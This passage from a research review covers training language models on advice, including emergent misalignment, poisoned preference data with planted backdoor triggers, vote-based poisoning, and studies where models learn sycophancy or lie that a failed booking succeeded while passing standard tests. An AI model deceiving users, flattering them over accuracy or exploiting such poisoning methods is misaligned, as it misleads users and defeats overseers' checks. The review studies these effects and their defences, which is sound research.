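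Kaur and colleagues traced the loss to forks, points where several next words are plausible and may lead to different lines of reasoning. They count a position as a fork if the teacher gives no token more than 25% probability. In one model's reasoning, full solutions cut the typical share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. A teacher without the solution tended to favour words that start a reconsideration, while a teacher with it penalised them. When limited to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. With over 30,000 tokens to think, they did worse because they stopped early. They had learned to be brief from a teacher that could be brief because it had the solution, which they lacked.

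### Choosing what the teacher sees

Robert and Qader (2026) argue in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review from August, that these failures come from the kind of information in the teacher's prompt and not from self-distillation itself. Their test, taken from robotics, is whether the student could work out that information from what it will see in use. In one experiment, a driving program learned with an exact layout of the scene, and a second program with only a camera then learned to imitate it. This worked because the camera showed roughly what the layout did. By the same test, the hint about duplicates is fairly safe, but the client's definition of a quick pit stop is not.

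The comparison with the larger teacher supports this view, since the same method helped without the solution and did harm with it. The test is less reliable for ranking different kinds of information. Robert and Qader, who acknowledge that their ranking may contain errors, rank the final answer alone as riskier than a full solution, but Kaur and colleagues found that it did less damage. The effect of full solutions also depends on the student's mode. They lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 59.1% to 53.2% when it trained in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. With that mode off during training, the average stayed at 59.0%.

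Criticism tied to the faulty step, as in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, is one of the more promising alternatives. The larger model that wrote the critiques had to copy the student's correct steps word for word, because when it only wrote that a step was correct, the teacher lowered the probability of the student's correct steps too. The experiment used one small model, 282 training problems and 30 test problems with 12 answers each, so the critiques' 5.27-point lead over full solutions is 19 answers out of 360. The researchers also used those test problems to choose each method's best checkpoint. The 16-point lead over GRPO is large enough to take seriously, but the lead over full solutions needs a bigger test.

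Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They marked the first error in each wrong attempt, then measured how much more the teacher's probabilities shifted there than at correct sentences. When a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher had a reference solution in its prompt, the shifts hardly differed. When it had a critique written by GPT-5.2, the shift at the error was 0.75 to 0.99 standard deviations larger. GPT-5.2 had been given the same reference solution. Its critique helped because it had already compared the solution with the attempt, which the teacher doesn't do when it only scores tokens.

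Small models have difficulty finding their own errors. Qwen3-1.7B found a real error in about 20% of its own wrong attempts, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.2. A person who can point to the faulty line therefore gives the model information that a textbook solution doesn't. Critiques also made the model more likely to start a correction after an error. On logic puzzles, a word such as "wait" or "but" became the most likely next token at 23.9% of positions after an error with critiques, compared with 4.9% with the reference solution.

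Another approach is to vary what the teacher sees. In *MASS*, Liu, Noroozi and Madhow (2026) hide different parts of a solution in several copies of the teacher's prompt and average the resulting probabilities. This approximates the average teacher, which is the best target for a student that can't see the hint. Qwen3-4B scored 67.7% on three competitions after this training, compared with 62.7% after training with the full solution and 61.2% before any of this training. It also kept more of its expressions of doubt.

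*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) makes the student follow the teacher less closely where the two disagree strongly. For example, if the teacher gives one of two actions a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, an equal blend of the two sets the target at 0.5. The method improved accuracy on science questions by up to 4.2% over earlier methods and kept the answers more varied. But when the two disagree because the student is badly wrong and the hint is good, the method weakens the correction where the student most needs it.

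Yang and colleagues use the teacher only to scale updates. A verifier determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely, and the teacher determines how much each token contributes. For example, if a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58, then at the start of training a token the teacher strongly disfavours gets −0.64 and one it strongly favours gets −0.52. Every token in the attempt still becomes less likely, so the teacher can't push the student towards the solution's wording.

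This method averaged 56.2% on five tests with images and text, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for self-distillation with full solutions. The teacher's influence never exceeds 10% of a token's advantage and fades to zero after 50 of the 200 training steps, so a gain of 2.3 points over GRPO is surprisingly large and worth trying to reproduce. The method does not help when every attempt fails, because there is no advantage to scale.

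### Keeping old abilities

Training on advice can also damage what the model already knew. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) measured this in 1,200 training runs with two models and five tasks. They recorded acquisition, the gain in accuracy on the new task, and retention, the change in the average score on five general tests.

Two of the tasks contradicted what the models had already learned. One rotated the compass directions by a quarter turn, and the other used base-nine arithmetic, which the models weren't told. In base nine, 153 − 140 is still written as 13, but its value is twelve in base ten. These tasks resemble situations where advice overrides a default, such as when a client defines a common word in an unusual way.

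Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers produced the most learning in eight of the ten combinations of model and task, but it reduced retention by 3 to 21 points in those eight. Self-distillation retained more than fine-tuning for the same amount learned in 17 of 20 versions with Qwen2.5-7B and 14 of 20 with Ministral 3 3B. The better method therefore depends on how much a developer cares about the model's other abilities.

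For the contradictory tasks, training on the teacher's attempts worked better than training on the student's, with a median gain of 8 points and almost no effect on retention. Training on a student's own attempts usually works better, but a model that always counts in base ten seldom starts an answer in base nine, so it gets little practice at continuing one from its own attempts.

Letting the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's also helped. On base-nine arithmetic, tuning this speed raised Qwen's acquisition by 42 points and lowered its retention by 0.6 points. But at the fastest speed tested, Qwen ended at or below its original accuracy on every task. The direction of the KL divergence mattered less. Qwen retained slightly less with forward KL than with reverse KL, while Ministral usually retained slightly more.

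None of the five retention tests is mainly about arithmetic or directions, so their scores would barely change if a model kept using base nine when nobody wanted it to. That is the kind of harm to expect from advice that applies only in some situations.

It is unclear whether self-distillation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Robert and Qader suggest that fine-tuning causes the most forgetting, self-distillation less, and reinforcement learning with one reward per attempt the least, but they note that the results conflict. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO damaged earlier abilities less than GRPO did, while *Denser ≠ Better* found that self-distillation caused more forgetting when a model learned several tasks in sequence. Zuin and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question because it didn't include reinforcement learning.

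### How much the solution contributes

Researchers disagree about whether training with full solutions helps. For Qwen3-8B on the same three competitions, Kaur and colleagues measured a loss of 5.7 points, Hossain and colleagues a gain of 0.1, and Liu and colleagues a gain of 3.0. The amount of training may explain some of the variation, since Kaur's team used about 15,000 attempts and Hossain's 3,200. Thinking mode probably matters too. In Hossain's smallest model, 55% of the difference between teacher and student came from the instructions that switch it on, and 30% from the content of the solution.

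Hossain and colleagues also cut off the small model's attempts partway and had it continue them. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution in its prompt and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The solution therefore makes the most difference on failed attempts, where the student is also least able to imitate a teacher that can see the solution.

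They responded by training only on attempts that reached the right answer, which raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 3.2 points. On those attempts, however, a teacher with an empty or unrelated reference gave nearly the same probabilities as one with the solution, so what the student learned from them can't have come mainly from the solution. The method also skips almost every problem on which all attempts fail, which are the ones where a stuck model needs advice.

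Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, followed the solution's effect through four stages in three sizes of Qwen3:

1. Can the teacher use the solution? It can. On problems the 8-billion-parameter model had never solved in 12 attempts, accuracy rose from 0% to 58.6%. Across the three models, about a third of the confirmed improvements closely copied the supplied solution.
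2. Does the solution improve the teacher's token probabilities as training targets? Not reliably. The solution changed these probabilities, but the changes didn't consistently separate correct attempts from wrong ones. When asked directly, teachers with the solution recognised only 13% to 25.5% of passages that contained an error.
3. Does the student learn from those targets? It often improves, but the largest gains didn't need the solution.
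4. Does the student use what it learned when it works alone? Students that trained on verified corrections became better at predicting similar corrections, but no more reliable at recovering from errors. This was a small pilot, and the models already solved 86% to 92% of the test problems.

The largest lasting gains came in the third stage, from a teacher in thinking mode and a student with that mode off. When the team removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, the students did even better, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion one. The student was mostly learning to do without thinking mode what the same model could already do with it. Without this comparison, the team would have attributed the gains to the solution.

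A model can still learn something from solutions. In another test, the teacher and student copies were both in thinking mode, so without the solution the teacher would have been identical to the student and taught it nothing. A method called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Standard training with the solution lowered them by 1.9 to 3.6 points.

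All of this concerns worked solutions written before the model made its mistake. The results with critiques suggest that the model may retain more from a person's comment on the actual mistake after the second stage. To test this, researchers would need to train two copies of the model in the same way, except that only one receives the comments.

### Evidence from inside the model

The four-stage audit measured answers and token probabilities, not activations. Training changed the students' weights, but the audit doesn't show whether a student without the hint now processes a problem the way the original model did with the hint.

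Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, come closer to the model's internal processing by replacing the teacher's hint with a change to its activations. They have a model attempt 512 problems four times each. They separate the attempts that reach the right answer within a token limit from all the others, average the activations in each group at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction d in the space of activations. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, and at each token a program changes its activations h to

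h + α · ‖h‖ · d,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength of the change. The student then learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on its own attempts, without any change to its activations.

A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 67.6% to 71.9% on four competitions, compared with 69.0% after training with full solutions. Random, shuffled and reversed directions made the model worse as training went on, so the gain depends on the particular direction used. Part of the direction's effect seems to be to make the model finish sooner, because a direction built only from short and long correct attempts also improved the scores. With a direction built from just 16 problems, the model reached 70.8%.

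This shows that a pattern in the teacher's activations can produce useful training targets, but the student may not have acquired the same pattern. Lu and colleagues judged the student by its accuracy, and it could have learned to give similar outputs in another way. The direction also came from the model's own successes, so no adviser was involved.

A more direct test would record activations from the original model with and without a hint, and from the trained model without it. If training had taught the model to process problems as if it had the hint, its activations should have shifted towards those of the original model with the hint. Researchers could then reverse that shift and check whether the new behaviour disappeared. *Representational Inertia* did something similar for ordinary fine-tuning by inserting the original model's activations.

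## Advice that is wrong or malicious

Programs that learn from instruction usually depend on an unstated assumption that the instructor is honest and right. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (Mohan and Klenk, 2022) makes this assumption explicit. Its Soar agent, AILEEN, learns concepts such as "cylinder" and "left of" from a trainer who arranges objects on a simulated table. The paper lists learning from impasses among its commitments, along with "a benevolent interactive trainer", who wants the agent to learn correct definitions and gives it correct information when it asks.

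An agent that asks for advice only when its knowledge runs out has little with which to check the answer, so it is hard for it to avoid assuming the advice is correct. Judging the value of advice was the last of the five classic steps in learning from advice, but Najar and Chetouani note that researchers often merge it with the two steps before it into a single training process. Such a system does not separately judge whether the advice was good. Maclin and Shavlik's network could unlearn a bad rule, but only because it kept receiving rewards from the game.

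### How far to trust an adviser

Suppose a system is 95% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and an adviser who is right 90% of the time says no. If their errors are independent, the chance that the system is right and the adviser wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The system's answer is therefore right with probability

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68,

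so the system should keep it. A system that is only 50% sure should switch.

| System's confidence in its answer | After a 90%-reliable adviser disagrees |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 68% |
| 99% | 92% |

A system should switch to the adviser's answer when the adviser's reliability exceeds the system's confidence in its own answer, so a system that is 50% sure should follow anyone who does better than chance. A stalled system therefore relies most on advice when it is least able to check it, and it also suffers most from misjudging the adviser. If an adviser believed to be right 90% of the time is right only 60% of the time, a system that was 99% sure still keeps its answer, but one that was 50% sure switches and becomes 90% confident in an answer that is only 60% likely to be right.

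Overconfidence causes the opposite mistake, in which the system keeps its answer when it should switch. If a system reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, its answer has a 31% chance of being right after the disagreement.

### Mistakes, shared beliefs and sabotage

Most bad advice is probably given in good faith. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes ordinary noise in human preferences to hard judgements, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators. Wang and colleagues, who had players advise a Minecraft agent, call expert guidance "often unstructured and unreliable". Asking several people can correct mistakes they make independently. If three people are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

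Asking more people doesn't help if they share a mistaken belief. Suppose a system is 95% sure the answer is yes, but two advisers, each right 90% of the time, say no. The first reply lowers the chance that the system is right to 68%. If the second adviser judged independently, the chance falls to 19%, and the system should accept the advisers' answer. If the second adviser learned the answer from the first, or both relied on the same faulty manual, the second reply adds no information and the chance stays at 68%. The system can't tell which case it is in from the replies alone.

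When advisers contradict each other, counting votes is a poor way to decide. One adviser who is right 90% of the time outweighs two who are right 70% of the time, by odds of 9 to about 5.4. Sometimes both sides are right, as with the two clients' definitions of a quick pit stop. A model that averaged the two definitions would be wrong for both clients, so the system should record which client each answer applies to.

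A malicious adviser chooses when to give wrong advice. Someone who answers 99 questions correctly and lies on the hundredth has a measured reliability of 99%, and can save the lie for a question the system cannot check.

### From one task to many

A bad hint in a prompt can do a lot of damage, but only in tasks that use the prompt, and deleting the hint ends the effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which a model's prompt included eight examples of bad financial or sports advice. The model gave harmful answers about a third of the time when the examples were presented as demonstrations, and about 1% of the time or less when they were presented as documents.

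A bad hint trained into a model's weights stays there and can affect every user. If a model answers a million questions a day and a wrong hint applies to one in 1,000 of them, the model gives up to 1,000 wrong answers a day until someone notices. Methods that save human effort can multiply the error before training starts. For example, the reviewer model in the coaching experiment by Alakuijala's team would have spread a wrong hint as widely as a right one.

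### Narrow bad advice, broad bad behaviour

Training can also spread the harm to subjects the advice didn't cover. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending violence or declaring that AI should enslave humans. It did so in 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. With GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The team first reported this effect in 2025 and calls it emergent misalignment.

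The effect did not appear when the users in the training data asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The code was the same, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent.

Training a model on bad advice can also make it give misaligned answers on other subjects. In a 2025 follow-up, Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, such as telling a kayaker that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. Up to 40% of the models' answers to other questions were misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice, on 168 prompts about other subjects.

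In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment each time. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features, to find which features had become more active. The most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

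One explanation for why training on bad advice makes a language model misbehave more widely is that the model has learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Acting more like a villain makes the bad advice easier to predict, but a villain also gives bad answers about everything else. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters. Blocking a group of persona directions in the model's activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it wouldn't work as a way to learn from advice safely.

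Training on even harmless mistakes can make a model misaligned. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. The model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most absurd mathematics. The less it had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became. After training, it gave the wrong answers in its own writing but still favoured the true ones in multiple-choice questions, so it seems to have learned to say things it represents as false.

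The team also trained the model on two sets of examples giving false versions of 12 recent events. One set came from instructions to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a coherent story in which the outcome had really happened. Training on the examples from the story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. An adviser's correction may therefore be safer to internalise if it comes with reasons that make it believable. True advice might also do harm if the model firmly disbelieves it, though Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test that.

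### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment and scored more than a million answers. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Other teams have found it in much smaller models after training on bad advice, so the size threshold may apply mainly to code. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original 20% came from eight questions the original team picked because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

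Misalignment rates of a few percent mean little. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, while another team found 4.01% after training on malicious code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that these rates depend on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

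The main reason these findings may not apply to human advisers is that the strongest results come from thousands of bad answers that a language model wrote on request. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used text written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Honest advisers also give mostly good advice, whereas misalignment in the OpenAI experiments appeared once 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code, were wrong. There is good evidence that a large, consistent body of bad advice can change a model's general behaviour, but only weak evidence that occasional human mistakes will.

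### Repairs and what they hide

One fix is to stop training early. In the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the last version without measurable misalignment had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. Betley's team doubts that stopping early is enough, because their model kept getting better at the task after misalignment began. The two results are compatible, because a model stopped early can miss some of what it was supposed to learn. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, it missed between nothing and about a quarter.

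Training the model on good examples afterwards can also repair it. At OpenAI, 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first needed only 40 examples of good financial advice to repair a model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the team matched their lengths.

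Developers can also dilute the bad data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, only one of which became clearly misaligned. Bad advice from real users would be diluted in the same way. However, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on diluted data can still misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data. The cue was a request to format the answer as a Python string for models trained on insecure code, and a mention of preparing a class for models trained on code written for teaching.

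| Attempt to prevent misalignment | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 good chat examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Have users ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

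Later training on good examples worked much better than dilution here. But a developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have thought all four models were fine. The effects of bad advice about one kind of task may show up only when the model is given that kind of task again, so tests should include questions that resemble the advice.

### Poisoned feedback

According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that someone who deliberately corrupts preference data can plant a backdoor. The backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Later work found DPO more vulnerable than RLHF with a separate reward model. The attackers in these studies could edit the training data.

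*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user, who can only write prompts and vote on the answers, can change what a model tells other users. The simulated attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes makes a false statement, and upvotes the answer when it does. The developer then trains on these votes along with everyone else's, so the attacker's votes change what the model tells all its users. Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

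After the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on between 51% and 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the share was still 73%, so the number of malicious votes mattered more than their proportion of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's votes all move the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other things and don't counteract them.

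The effect was weaker on open questions, where the invented facts didn't appear in the model's own answers until the team used 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, and then in only 16% of answers. Insecure code took far fewer examples, as 200 malicious ones led the model to write it in 60% of its solutions. The model presumably knew both ways of writing the code already, so the votes only had to change its preference. With DPO, the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. This is much weaker than the main method's effect, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They didn't test any company's feedback system, which may limit or filter votes.

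Attacks that look harmless alone can succeed together. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% (90) of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the resulting backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training afterwards reduced that rate to almost zero. Flipping 5% of the preferences used to train a reward model also achieved little by itself. When the team did both, the backdoor survived the preference training. A developer who checks each source of advice separately would miss this kind of attack. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

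### Defences

The best defence is to train only on advice whose result passes a verifier, as Chen and colleagues did with unit tests. If a verifier also sets the reward, there are no preference labels to poison. But a verifier catches only the faults it tests for. The insecure code in Hillel's experiment worked as well as the secure version, so it would have passed an ordinary unit test.

Filters that check the text of the advice are less useful. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The toxic persona feature may give an earlier warning, because it became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

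Developers can estimate an adviser's reliability by mixing in questions with known answers. An adviser who gets 90 out of 100 right probably has a true reliability between 84% and 96%. The estimate holds only for similar questions, and a saboteur can answer the easy ones honestly. Limiting how many votes count from each account should also help, because the number of malicious votes matters so much, though an attacker could open more accounts. Some training methods tolerate wrong labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists separate methods for random errors and for attacks, but *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which existing defences gave only limited protection.

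A second adviser helps if the two are independent. When two people who are each right 90% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 98.8% of the time. They agree on only 82% of questions, so a developer who keeps only the answers they agree on loses some good advice along with the bad. A language model is a cheap second adviser, but training other models on what it writes carries a risk. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the rest could still make that model misaligned, so a developer can't tell whether such text is safe to train on by reading it.

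If developers record who gave each piece of advice, they can delete everything from an adviser who turns out to be unreliable, and then retrain. Without that record, they have to trace the harm back to individual examples, which works only modestly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. When they removed the 20% of examples they estimated had contributed most and retrained, the rate fell only to about 40%. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, was enough to produce the full effect. Developers therefore have to remove nearly all the bad advice, which is much easier with a good record than by guessing from the advice's effects.

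Keeping new training in a separate adapter makes it reversible, since removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Merging the adapter into the model, as Alakuijala's team did, gives up this option. If an adapter combines many people's advice, removing it also removes the good advice. Separate adapters for separate advisers would avoid this, but developers would then need to make them work together. Somebody also has to notice the problem before removing the adapter, which is difficult if the model misbehaves only on questions that resemble the bad advice.

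### When nothing can check the advice

Unverified advice is less risky when its results can be checked or when it affects only the person who gave it. A mathematician's suggestion about an open problem can be wrong without much harm, because a proof checker will still reject a bad proof. A client's definition of "quick" has no independent check, but an AI system can keep it in that client's notes, where it affects nobody else.

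General advice about matters of judgement is harder to check. An experienced manager may tell an agent which job applicants to prefer, or a doctor may recommend a treatment whose results take years to appear. The agent can ask for reasons and consult people with different training, but their agreement may only reflect a shared belief. Approval is no better a test, since people also approve of answers that flatter them. Developers could keep this advice in notes until outcomes support it, but that delays the benefit, and some questions will never have outcomes to check against.

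## Models that learn to please or persuade their advisers

Even an honest adviser who is usually right can teach a model bad habits if training rewards the model for the adviser's approval. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards answers that advisers approve of.
2. Advisers sometimes approve of wrong answers.
3. A capable model can find the kinds of wrong answer they approve of.
4. Training can therefore raise approval without raising correctness.

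Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its adviser approves of 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. If the model's wrong answers become more convincing, so that the adviser approves of 65% of them, overall approval rises to 80%. The model is still wrong as often as before, but a developer who tracked only approval would think it had improved.

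The first premise is true of any system trained on ratings or preferences, including those that use a reward model, but not of systems whose reward is set by a verifier. The other premises need evidence.

### Approval of wrong answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

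The team analysed 15,000 comparisons from an existing collection to see whether people favour this behaviour. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias is modest, but training applies it many thousands of times.

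Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeable answer higher 95% of the time. The agreeable answers were unusually persuasive, each the best of 4,096 attempts, and the workers couldn't look anything up. Ordinary flattery would presumably do less well, but the second premise is still well supported.

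### From approval to manipulation

The evidence that training makes models exploit these weaknesses is more mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more biased in its feedback and more likely to repeat users' mistakes, though it was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage began.

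Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this argument on people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 45 people judged answers and programs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

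These numbers are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They argue that this experiment doesn't show that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, though they don't dispute that it does.

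An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), found much more extreme behaviour. The team repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

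In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs. Only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging the urge. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice, using background information in its prompt to tell them apart. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored about the same as before training, because the tests didn't resemble the conversations in which it misbehaved.

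Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, and they admit that some of the settings are unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence for the third premise, because even a small model with safety training found the weakness within a few rounds. The experiment can't show how many real users have such weaknesses.

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward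 signal.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had noticed the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users liked the new version in trials. Those trials measured approval, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well in them. The case fits the argument closely, but it is weaker as proof of the cause, because OpenAI was also adjusting the model's default personality in the same update and the diagnosis is the company's own.

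### Where the habit comes from

More recent measurements suggest that preference training is only part of the cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the end of pretraining to release. They separated how far a user's suggestion moves a model from how sure the model was beforehand. The model's lead is

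lead = ln( probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer ),

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.75 and the suggested one 0.25. Its own answer leads by about 1.1 in natural log-odds, so a suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 2 makes it switch. After further training, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, a lead of about 3.9. The same shift now leaves its own answer at 0.87, so it doesn't switch. The model looks more independent, but the suggestion affected it as much as before, and it would also be harder to correct when it was wrong.

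Even before fine-tuning, models gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. But they mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." By contrast, most of the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and each abandoned between 6% and 52% of those it had held most firmly.

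Naming an alternative had a larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" to a model that had already answered correctly, fine-tuned models switched in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came with the original question. Some gave up their firmest answers about as often as their least firm ones. Such a model would accept a wrong correction as easily as a right one. Qwen2.5, however, gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

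In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave way most after learning to imitate example answers, and preference training then made it give way less. In the OLMo 2 family, every training stage made the model give way more. Yao and colleagues conclude that the training recipe matters, though they can't say which part of it is responsible. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so the results don't establish how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

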